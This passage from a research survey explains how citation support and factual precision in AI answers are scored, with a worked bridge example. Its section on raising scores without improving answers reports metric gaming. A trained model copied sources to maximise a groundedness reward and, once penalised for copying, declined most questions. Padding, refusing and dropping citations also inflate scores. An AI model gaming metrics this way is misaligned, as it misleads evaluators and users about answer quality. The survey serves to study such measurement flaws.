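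5. The researchers pair every passage with each fact alone and with the combined claim. The passage without the station's date fails to support S1 but still supports "Ada Renn designed the Veldon Bridge."

The same claim therefore appears with both labels, depending on the passage, so a model can't learn to accept claims just because they sound plausible. Topic doesn't help either, because every passage is about the same bridge.

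The other method starts with a real document, which makes the training passages more natural. The researchers divide the document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. They then delete the sentences of each part one at a time and check which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. They also compare each summary with the other two parts, which are on a related topic but may not contain the same facts.

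The two methods produced 14,000 synthetic examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 examples from ANLI to train the largest version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters. Removing the synthetic examples reduced its accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Three of the researchers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples themselves, settled their disagreements, and found that about a fifth of the automatic labels were wrong.

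MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. It should reject S3, but its verdict on S1 depends on whether the evaluator supplies the two passages separately or together. By default, MiniCheck compares the claim with each document separately and accepts it if any one document supports all of it, so S1 fails. If the evaluator puts both passages into one document, S1 should pass. The score doesn't identify which fact lacks support, so the evaluator has to split the claim and check each part to find out.

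#### AttrScore and HallOumi

Yue and colleagues trained AttrScore's checkers mostly on existing data. They took 20,000 examples each from question answering, fact-checking and entailment datasets, plus 3,800 from summarization. For the fact-checking data, they kept the claims and evidence and converted the labels to "attributable", "extrapolatory" and "contradictory".

The question answering data needed more work because it contained only correct answers. For a question about which apostle had a thorn in his side, the answer in the original passage is Paul. Yue and colleagues made contradictory examples by changing the answer to "Phillip", or by keeping the answer and replacing "Paul" with "John" in the passage. For an extrapolatory example, they replaced the passage with one about thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet. They used ChatGPT to rewrite the short answers as full sentences.

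These examples should help a model recognize S3, whose passage lacks the necessary fact. They are less useful for a partly supported sentence, such as S1 with only passage 1, because none of the constructed question answering examples combines a supported detail with an unsupported one. MiniCheck deliberately creates data with this combination.

HallOumi is a larger open checker that researchers used in audits of Google's AI Overviews in 2026. The classifier version has 8 billion parameters, about ten times as many as MiniCheck, and gives each statement a verdict with a confidence score. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, applied it to answers to thousands of health questions. They sorted the statements into four groups:

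- Supported: at least one cited page supports the statement.
- Unsupported: the researchers could read every cited page, and none supports it.
- Indeterminate: no readable page supports it, but at least one cited page was unavailable.
- Uncited: Google attached no citation.

S3 would be unsupported if passage 1 were a readable page and indeterminate if the page had disappeared. S1 would probably be unsupported, because no single page contains both of its facts. The indeterminate group matters for live web pages because counting every missing page as a failure mixes download problems with problems in the answer. HallOumi also seems strict. In a sample of 100 statements, its verdict differed from the human label on 19, and in 16 of those it rejected a statement that people accepted.

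#### Size and cost

Tang and colleagues measured the cost of running several scorers on about 13,000 claims. They converted the running time on their own hardware into cloud rental prices and used 2024 prices for commercial models.

| Scorer | Parameters | Training examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, simpler version | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 |
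| T5 entailment model trained on mixed data | 11 billion | 1.7 million | $7.39 |
| MiniCheck, largest version | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | Not public | None for this task | $107 |

SummaC is much smaller than AlignScore but costs more to run, because it runs the model once for every pair of sentences. MiniCheck and GPT-4 have similar accuracy, but MiniCheck costs about 2 cents per thousand claims and GPT-4 about $8. At MiniCheck's rate, checking the claims in Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews would have cost less than $2, assuming sources of similar length, compared with nearly $100,000 for human verdicts.

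### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no additional training, only a prompt, which typically contains the task, the definition of each label, the claim, the passage and the required format of the verdict. Yue and colleagues tell the model that it is an "Attribution Validator", define contradictory and extrapolatory errors, and then give it the question, the answer and the cited reference. An evaluator can change the standard just by editing the prompt, whereas a trained checker needs new data.

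Some evaluators score relevance and support separately. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-mini. For each citation, the judge decided whether the source was relevant to the claim and whether it supported the claim. One claim described the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. That citation passes on relevance but fails on support. S3 would get the same result, because passage 1 is about the right bridge but doesn't mention its listing. S1 passes on both if the judge sees both passages.

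Judges sometimes confuse whether a source is relevant with whether it supports the claim. When Leung and colleagues compared verdicts from six models, most disagreements about relevance concerned sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim, a case the relevance rubric didn't cover. Instructing the judge in the prompt to ignore truth and support when it rates relevance can prevent some of this confusion.

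#### Binary and graded rubrics

A binary rubric permits only "supported" or "unsupported". A graded one might give 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. With only passage 1 available, S1 should get 0 on the binary rubric and 0.5 on the graded one. The graded score is more informative, but the evaluator still has to choose how to count it. Leung and colleagues intended their rubric to be binary, but the models sometimes returned 0.5. They counted scores of 0.5 or higher as passes, so a half-supported claim would pass, although it should fail under AIS.

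#### Quoted evidence

A prompt can also require the judge to copy the words in the passage that support the claim. For S1, the judge would need to quote the opening date from passage 1 and the designer from passage 2. It would find nothing to quote for S3. A simple program can confirm that each quotation appears in the passage, which exposes invented evidence. The quotations also let a person check the verdict quickly.

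Requesting the quotation before the verdict makes sense because a language model writes its output in order, so the quotation can influence the verdict. A quotation written afterwards may only justify a choice the model has already made. Even a real quotation doesn't guarantee support. A judge could quote "The Veldon Bridge opened in 1931" as evidence for S3, and the program would find those words in passage 1.

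#### Panels

Several judges can assess the same claim, with a majority vote or a person settling disagreements. Leung and colleagues used six models to help create the correct labels for their test. All six agreed on 870 of 1,248 decisions. A person reviewed every decision and chose the final label for the 378 on which the models disagreed. Only one model disagreed in 44% of those cases, and the models split evenly in 12%.

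This is a sensible way to direct human attention to difficult cases, but models can also agree on a wrong verdict. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. The models agreed closely with each other, with a Cohen's kappa (a two-rater counterpart of Fleiss' kappa) of 0.83, but only moderately with human labels, at about 0.47. Models from different companies can evidently make the same mistakes, so extra judges add less independent evidence than the number of votes suggests.

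#### Cost per verdict

Using prices from June 2026, Leung and colleagues estimated that a verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 49 times as much as one from GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest model in the test, while one from GPT-5-mini cost about twice as much. Each citation needs two calls if the judge assesses relevance and support separately, and a panel of six judges multiplies the number of calls by six. Paying more brought little benefit on this task, since the differences among the eight judges on factual support were within the margin of error.

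An evaluator can save money by checking several claims in one call. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a document and its whole summary at once, which cut the cost on two datasets from $16.70 to $6.72 with similar accuracy. This works well for summaries because all their sentences share one source, but it saves much less on cited answers, where each sentence may have a different source.

LLM judges are also less predictable than trained checkers. Ding and colleagues found that their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, could give different scores to the same input, and 15% of its responses contained no valid score. Evaluators therefore need a rule for claims without a verdict. Excluding these claims could distort the results if the judge fails more often on difficult ones.

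### Choices that change the verdict

A verdict depends heavily on factors outside the model. Two evaluators can run the same scorer on the same answer and get different results because they prepared the input differently.

#### How much of the page the scorer sees

A citation usually points to a whole page, but the scorer may receive only the paragraph that the search system retrieved. Suppose passage 1 comes from a long article that gives the bridge's listing date further down. S3 fails if the scorer receives only passage 1 and passes if it receives the whole article. Scoring against the whole article is fairer because a reader who follows the link can read all of it, but scoring against the passage alone better tests whether the system used what it retrieved.

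Long pages may also exceed a scorer's input limit. Yue and colleagues cut documents at 2,048 tokens for two of their judges, so any evidence after that point could not have affected the verdict. Raising the limit doesn't always help. The entailment model that did badly on LFQA in Ding and colleagues' tests performed no better when they doubled its limit from 256 to 512 tokens.

#### Whether the scorer sees the question

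Short answers make little sense without the question. If a user asks when the Veldon Bridge opened and the system answers "1931", the answer alone doesn't show what happened in 1931. AutoAIS and AttrScore therefore include the question in the scorer's input.

A user's question can contain details that the cited source doesn't support. For example, a user might ask who designed "the listed Veldon Bridge" and get the answer "Ada Renn", with a citation to passage 2, which supports the name but doesn't say the bridge is listed. A scorer that treats the question and answer as one claim may reject the citation, while one that uses the question only for context should accept it. The second approach seems fairer, since the user introduced the detail.

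For longer answers, an evaluator can instead rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, as with "the Veldon Bridge" in S1 and S3. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 do this on seven datasets. The rewriting changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but didn't improve accuracy. The source often supplies the missing context. If a passage is entirely about one bridge, a scorer can probably link "it" to that bridge.

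#### Whether the scorer reads passages singly or together

S1 fails in every family if the scorer checks its two passages separately and requires one of them to support all of S1, but it can pass if the scorer checks them together. MiniCheck's default assumes that a single document can support each claim. Tang and colleagues found this adequate for the datasets they studied, but the assumption is a poor one for research reports, whose sentences often combine several sources.

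Joining passages creates a longer input, which is harder for entailment models and may exceed their input limit. But the scorer can then detect conflicts between sources, such as the one between the travel blog and the encyclopedia over the bridge's length. A scorer that scores each passage separately and takes the highest score will accept a claim that either source supports.

#### Whether the judge uses what it already knows

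S3 is true, so a model that learned about the bridge's listing during training might accept the claim even though passage 1 doesn't support it. The score would then partly measure whether the answer agrees with what the judge learned in training. The risk is probably greatest for large language models, which are trained on the most text, but entailment models and checkers also start from models trained on large amounts of text.

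Prompts can instruct the judge to use only the passage, and requiring a quotation makes it harder for the judge to rely on memory. Altering the source directly tests which of the two the judge uses. In Yue and colleagues' example about the apostle, the answer "Paul" is correct, but the edited passage gives John. A judge that follows the passage will label the answer contradictory, while one that relies on memory will accept it.

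Judges can't ignore everything they know, because they need general knowledge to understand the passage. A judge should use arithmetic to accept that a bridge opened in 1931 turned 90 in 2021, but it should not use its memory of the listing date to accept S3, because the citation is supposed to provide that date.

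## Citation recall and citation precision

An evaluator can combine verdicts on single claims into a score for a whole answer by counting sentences or citations. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that are fully supported by their cited passages. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help support their sentence. The two scores can differ widely. If an answer has ten sentences and only one citation, which fully supports its sentence, precision is 100% and recall is 10%.

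### The 2023 audit of search engines

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang defined both measures in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Their raters first set aside sentences that make no statement about the outside world, such as questions to the user. Every other sentence needs a source, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Citation recall is the share of these sentences that pass the AIS test when all their citations are considered together.

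For precision, a citation counts as correct if it fully supports its sentence. A citation that gives only partial support also counts if the sentence's citations together give full support and none of them does so alone. This avoids penalizing sentences that combine sources, such as S1 in the Veldon Bridge answer.

In February and March 2023, the researchers put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The queries included past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators judged whether the cited sources supported the answers and rated how useful each answer seemed.

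| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, only about half of the sentences had full support, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their sentences. These figures describe products from early 2023. YouChat lowers the average recall, since the other three engines average 65%.

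The engines with higher precision tended to seem less useful. The correlation was −0.96, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, but it comes from four averages, so it is weak evidence about cited answers in general. The proposed explanation is that engines which copied or closely paraphrased their sources had higher precision, but the copied text didn't always answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was largely irrelevant.

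### The automatic version

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) replaced the raters with the T5 entailment model that AutoAIS also uses. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three datasets. Systems answer them from a fixed collection of 100-word passages and may cite up to three passages per sentence. Schreieder and colleagues found nine studies that reused ALCE, and only one other benchmark that was used more than once, which was used twice.

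Let φ(premise, hypothesis) be 1 if the model decides that the premise entails the hypothesis, and 0 if not. For a sentence s that cites the set of passages C:

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1; otherwise 0

A citation c in C is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

- φ(c, s) = 0, so c does not support the sentence alone.
- φ(C without c, s) = 1, so the other citations support it without c.

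precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations. A citation counts as precise only if its sentence has recall(s) = 1, because the test for irrelevance doesn't work on unsupported sentences. If all the citations together fail to support a sentence, the rest are unlikely to support it after one is removed, so bad citations would not be labeled "irrelevant".

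The Veldon Bridge answer, with a perfect entailment model, scores as follows:

| Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: It opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Renn. | Passages 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| S2: It is 400 metres long. | Passage 3 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S3: It has been listed since 1988. | Passage 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| S4: It replaced a ferry. | Nothing | 0 | No citations |
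| S5: It closed in 2004. | Passage 2 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| Whole answer | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Neither of S1's passages supports the whole sentence on its own, but removing either leaves part of it unsupported, so both citations are precise. F1 is 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.48. S2 gets full marks despite giving the wrong length, while S4 scores zero even though it is true.

Gao and colleagues didn't want to penalize citations just for being unnecessary. People often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice, and readers may appreciate it. But the rule reliably allows this only when each source supports the whole sentence. Suppose S1 also cited a fourth passage that gave only the opening date. Removing either passage 1 or the fourth passage would then make no difference, because the other would still supply the date. ALCE would therefore count both as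 irrelevant, and only one of S1's three citations would be precise. All three would count under Liu, Zhang and Liang's rule.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly penalizes some citations that provide partial support. They kept the simpler rule because they knew of no model that could recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried using it for this.

### Partial support and uncited sentences

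By 2024, stronger models made partial credit practical. *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2024), a study of citations in answers about long documents, used GPT-4o as the judge. A sentence gets 1 point of recall for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A citation is precise if it supports at least part of its sentence, even if the sentence lacks full support.

This doesn't change the Veldon Bridge scores, because each sentence has either full support or none. It would change them if S1 lacked its citation to passage 2, because only the date would then have support. The table shows this effect and the effect of leaving uncited sentences out of ALCE's recall.

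| Rule | Answer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Original | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ALCE | S1 cites only passage 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| LongCite | S1 cites only passage 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| ALCE, uncited sentences left out | Original | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| ALCE, uncited sentences left out | S3 and S5 lose their citations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One missing citation more than halves F1 under ALCE but lowers it by about a fifth under LongCite. LongCite's half point for partial support seems fair, since a reader can at least check the date. But it makes a recall of 0.50 ambiguous, because that score could mean that half the sentences have full support or that all of them have partial support.

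Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, also give half credit for both recall and precision. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations organized by the US standards agency NIST. To save money, the judges assessed only the first passage cited for each sentence, so they would never see S1's second citation, the designer's passage. The answer would get a recall of 0.30 and a precision of 0.375 with or without that citation, so a system would gain nothing by including it.

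*DR Tulu* (2025) uses citation scores to train a model that writes research reports, and what it calls "precision" is an even looser test. Its recall has the same three grades as LongCite's, but its precision depends only on whether the cited text is relevant to the claim, so S3's citation might pass.

Leaving uncited sentences out of the score is partly justified, because a sentence like S4 doesn't mislead readers about a source. But a system could then get a perfect score by removing the citations from S3 and S5 and changing nothing else, as the last row of the table shows.

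Some sentences don't need a citation, and the metrics also score these sentences differently. Suppose the answer began, "Here is what I found about the Veldon Bridge." ALCE would count this as an unsupported sixth sentence, lowering recall to 2/6, or 0.33. Liu, Zhang and Liang would exclude it, leaving recall at 0.40. LongCite gives full marks to uncited introductions, transitions and summaries, so recall would rise to 3/6, or 0.50.

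Published F1 scores also depend on whether F1 is calculated before or after averaging. On one of LongCite's datasets, GPT-4o has an average recall of 46.7, an average precision of 53.5 and an F1 of 46.7. The harmonic mean of the two averages is 49.9, so Zhang and colleagues evidently calculated F1 for each answer and then averaged the results. Both methods are valid, but their scores aren't comparable.

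### Is support enough?

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that support alone is a poor proxy for citation quality, partly because a good citation depends on what else the system could have cited. They describe an answer about inertia that cites the script of a science fiction film. The script supports the claim, but a physics book would be more credible and informative. ALCE can't detect this because it evaluates only the cited passages. It can also be too harsh, since a citation that supports half a sentence gets no credit even if the system retrieved nothing better.

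Xu, Qi and colleagues also assume that some sentences can't cite a retrieved passage, such as those that restate the question, draw a conclusion from earlier sentences or come from the model's own knowledge. They consider two or three labels too coarse, since an unnecessary citation does less harm than a misleading one. They conclude that a rater needs to see the question, the full answer and everything the system retrieved.

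Their annotators first decide whether each sentence comes from the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences or the model's own knowledge. They continue only with sentences based at least partly on the retrieved passages. They improve the citations for these sentences by deleting misleading, inferior or redundant ones and adding missing evidence or better sources. They then rate the original citations from 1 to 5, where 5 means full support with nothing missing or unnecessary, and 1 means no support or entirely misleading citations.

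The resulting dataset, CiteBench, contains ratings of 1,200 answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Each answer went through three independent rounds of annotation. Agreement on the ratings was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic version of CiteEval prompts GPT-4o to follow similar steps. On 1,000 of the answers, its correlation with the human ratings was much higher than that of ALCE's recall:

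| Metric | Model | Correlation per sentence | Correlation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE recall | T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.409 | 0.223 |
| LongCite recall | GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.526 |
| CiteEval | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.668 |

The comparison with ALCE overstates the case for CiteEval's principles. LongCite's recall measures only support, yet it achieves more than half of the improvement over ALCE, probably because of its stronger model, partial credit and more lenient treatment of uncited sentences. The annotators also followed CiteEval's own guidelines, so a metric built on those guidelines should match their ratings best. The correlations show that GPT-4o can apply CiteEval's definition of quality fairly well, but they don't show whether readers share that definition. Xu, Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to study users' trust and experience.

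The annotators' edits suggest the objection has some merit. About 57% added missing evidence or deleted an irrelevant citation, both of which concern support. The other 43% concerned redundancy or the choice of source, which support scores mostly don't measure.

CiteEval also has a serious gap. No retrieved passage supports S3 or S5, so the guidelines would attribute both to the model's own knowledge and exempt them from rating, even though their citations would mislead a reader. The false claim that the bridge closed in 2004, which cites a passage about the bridge's designer, wouldn't lower the score. Only 3.1% of the sentences in CiteBench fell into this category, so the exemption had little effect there, but it would matter more for a system that makes up more claims.

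The best reply to CiteEval is that support is narrower and easier to verify, because anyone with the claim and the cited text can check the verdict. Like groundedness, CiteEval has the practical drawback of needing the uncited sources that the system retrieved. Judging which source is best is harder still and depends on the user's purpose.

Researchers who measure support generally present it as one part of quality. Thakur and colleagues, for example, call it only one aspect of evaluation. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe separate assessments of whether documents are relevant, whether answers are complete and whether citations support them. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) uses three checks of increasing difficulty, starting with whether the link works and whether the page is on the claim's topic. Separate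 scores make problems easier to diagnose than a single score such as a 3 from CiteEval, which could mean that a citation is missing or that there are several too many.

Still, many papers call their support scores "citation quality", and CiteEval rightly objects that this term overstates what the scores measure. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) similarly criticizes evaluations that ignore whether a source suits the user's query. Scoring support and source quality separately would address both objections.

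### Raising the score without improving the answer

The easiest way to get a high citation score is to copy from the sources. Gao and colleagues tested this on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each have several correct short answers. ALCE measures correctness on ASQA as the share of those answers that appear in the text, and fluency with MAUVE, which compares the text with human writing.

| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Correctness | Fluency |
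|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, given five passages | 73.6 | 72.5 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| The top search result, copied whole | 99.4 | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Its first two sentences | 98.7 | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

Copying a passage gives almost perfect citation scores, and the problem shows up only in the other two measures. A copy of the whole passage contains nearly as many correct answers as ChatGPT's text but doesn't read like a human answer. A copy of just two sentences reads well but leaves out more than half of the correct answers that ChatGPT gives.

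Training a model to give supported answers can teach it to copy. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, for the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages supported. Copying raises this measure of groundedness because passages support sentences copied from them. On ASQA, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while the share of copied words rose from 38.8% to 72.8% and correctness fell from 45.5 to 27.6. With a penalty for copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of questions, and many of its sentences contained so little information that the question alone supported them, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

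Choosing among several answers can also inflate a score. Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. In the ASQA sample that people also judged, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points, but recall based on human judgments rose by only 4.6. Across the full ASQA set, correctness hardly changed.

Citing every passage for every sentence raises recall but usually lowers precision. If every sentence in the Veldon Bridge answer cited all three passages, S4 would gain the support it lacked, and recall would rise from 0.40 to 0.60. But only 4 of the 15 citations would be precise, so F1 would fall from 0.48 to 0.37.

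A system can avoid this penalty by citing longer passages. If the three passages formed one document and every sentence cited it, recall, precision and F1 would all be 0.60, but readers would have more text to search. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report average citation length. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, compared with 85 for LongCite-8B, a model they trained to cite individual sentences.

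Developers who want to please users have a reason to add citations even if precision suffers. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing pairs of answers from models with web search. Answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are only correlations, but they suggest that users' votes won't discourage excessive citation.

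Padding an answer raises its score when a metric gives full marks to sentences that need no citation. Adding five introductory or transitional sentences to the Veldon Bridge answer would raise its LongCite recall from 0.40 to 0.70. Xu, Qi and colleagues suspect that this rule favors long answers. LongCite-8B beat GPT-4o on LongCite's benchmark (F1 of 72.0 against 65.6) but scored far lower on CiteEval's (0.559 against 0.898). The benchmarks use different questions, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole reversal.

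An answer can score higher on all these metrics by saying less. If the Veldon Bridge answer contained only S1 and S2, its recall, precision and F1 would all be 1. The user would no longer read the false claim that the bridge closed in 2004, but would also miss two true facts, the listing and the ferry, and would still be given the wrong length.

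## Factual precision: FActScore and its successors

Factual precision metrics can catch errors that citation scores miss, such as the wrong length in the Veldon Bridge answer. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the metric that later ones extend or repair.

### How FActScore works

FActScore counts atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Min and colleagues considered whole sentences too coarse because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

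The automatic version scores a biography in four steps:

1. A program divides the biography into sentences, and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, breaks each sentence into atomic facts after reading some worked examples.
2. For each fact, a search component retrieves five passages of up to 256 tokens from the person's Wikipedia page.
3. A language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?" If it answers "True", the fact counts as supported.
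4. The evaluator calculates the share of supported facts in each biography and averages the shares.

For a response y with a list of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C:

f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

FActScore of a model = average of f(y) over the prompts that the model answers

The average leaves out every prompt the model declines to answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing when it is unsure. The score also doesn't penalize omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend publishing the share of refusals and the average number of facts alongside the score.

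The Veldon Bridge answer contains six atomic facts. With the encyclopedia as the knowledge source, they score as follows:

| Atomic fact | Encyclopedia entry | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Opened in 1931 | Yes |
| Ada Renn designed the bridge. | Renn's design | Yes |
| The bridge is 400 metres long. | 340 metres | No |
| The bridge has been listed since 1988. | Listed since 1988 | Yes |
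| The bridge replaced a ferry. | Replaced a ferry | Yes |
| The bridge closed in 2004. | Still carries traffic | No |

The encyclopedia supports four of the six, so f(y) is 4/6, or 0.67. (A splitter that separated the listing from its date would produce seven facts and a score of 0.71.)

### Three assumptions

The formula makes sense only if three things are true:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.
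- All facts are equally important.
- The source doesn't contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Biographies consist mostly of specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers many people and is reasonably consistent.

Even in biographies, some facts are debatable. When two annotators checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system wrote them. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to facts that people could reasonably judge either way. For example, the title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but he commercialized the metal detector rather than inventing it. Another 5% arose from inconsistencies in Wikipedia, which gives both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy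 See.

Equal weighting is the least realistic of the three assumptions. The false claim that the Veldon Bridge has closed could send a driver on a long detour, while an error of 60 metres in its length would affect few people. Each error lowers the answer's score by one-sixth.

### The 2023 human study

Min and colleagues asked three systems to write biographies of 183 people, chosen to cover different regions and levels of fame. InstructGPT split the biographies into atomic facts, and freelance annotators corrected the resulting lists. Other annotators with fact-checking experience then searched English Wikipedia and labelled each fact "supported", "not supported" or "irrelevant". Annotation cost about $4 per biography.

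| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |

PerplexityAI was the only one of the three systems that searched the web. It could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published label counts show that irrelevant facts lower the score just as unsupported ones do. Excluding irrelevant facts would have raised PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

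All three systems did worse on lesser-known people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the most obscure, and even PerplexityAI's fell by half.

Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning. Min and colleagues suggested two explanations: models start with widely published details, such as nationality and profession, and early errors lead to later ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation on GPT-4o. They put errors into a biography's first sentence, such as the wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue from there. The rest of the text was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after a correct first sentence, so the errors didn't spread. Zhao and colleagues concluded that accuracy falls mainly because the model runs out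 of facts it knows well.

The scores from 2023 are out of date. On the same 183 people, GPT-4o's precision was about 94.5% when Zhao and colleagues asked it for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500. They used a more lenient metric that also searches the web, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's 58.3%, but the metric is unlikely to explain the whole difference. GPT-4o is also an old model as of late 2026.

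### How close the automatic scores came

To replace the annotators, Min and colleagues tried several automatic estimators. In one, they asked ChatGPT whether each fact was true, and in another, they also gave it passages from Wikipedia. In a third, they gave the passages to a small LLaMA model and added a second check, which hid each word of the fact in turn, estimated how likely that word was given the Wikipedia text, and averaged the likelihoods. A fact had to pass both checks.

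| Source of the verdicts | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA with passages and second check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without passages, ChatGPT accepted most statements as true, including its own errors. The second check helps when a model accepts a false statement even with passages. For example, LLaMA accepted the statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of the name, but the second check rejected it because Wikipedia describes Oboh as a Canadian architect.

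The paper reports an error of less than 2 percentage points, but this holds only if the evaluator picks the best estimator for each system. The LLaMA estimator was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI. The estimator that uses ChatGPT with passages was 5 to 7 points too high for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but within a point for PerplexityAI. Someone testing a new model cannot know which estimator to trust without collecting human labels. Min and colleagues recommend running both.

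An estimator can get the overall score nearly right while misjudging many individual facts. On biographies written by ChatGPT, ChatGPT with passages was better than the LLaMA estimator at identifying unsupported facts, with an F1 of 80.2 against 70.5. But most of its mistakes were accepting facts it should have rejected, which inflated the overall score. LLaMA made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out.

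The estimators are more reliable for ranking systems. Both ranked the three systems correctly, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies. That comparison covered 6,500 biographies, which would have cost about $26,000 to check by hand.

### Facts that Wikipedia leaves out

FActScore marks a true claim as unsupported if Wikipedia omits it. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about lesser-known people. They found support for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere.

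The automatic version misses more supporting evidence because it searches only the subject's own page. Zhao and colleagues describe a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that says Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects this fact because Flaherty's page doesn't name the director, although the film's page confirms it.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. A model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's title. It then discards facts irrelevant to the prompt. For each remaining fact, it writes search queries (five by default) and judges the fact against the results.

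Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE and their own metric, BAFE, with human annotators on 786 facts from biographies. Three annotators with full web access judged each fact, and their majority verdict became the standard. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for any fact that Wikipedia doesn't support.

| Metric | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
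|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

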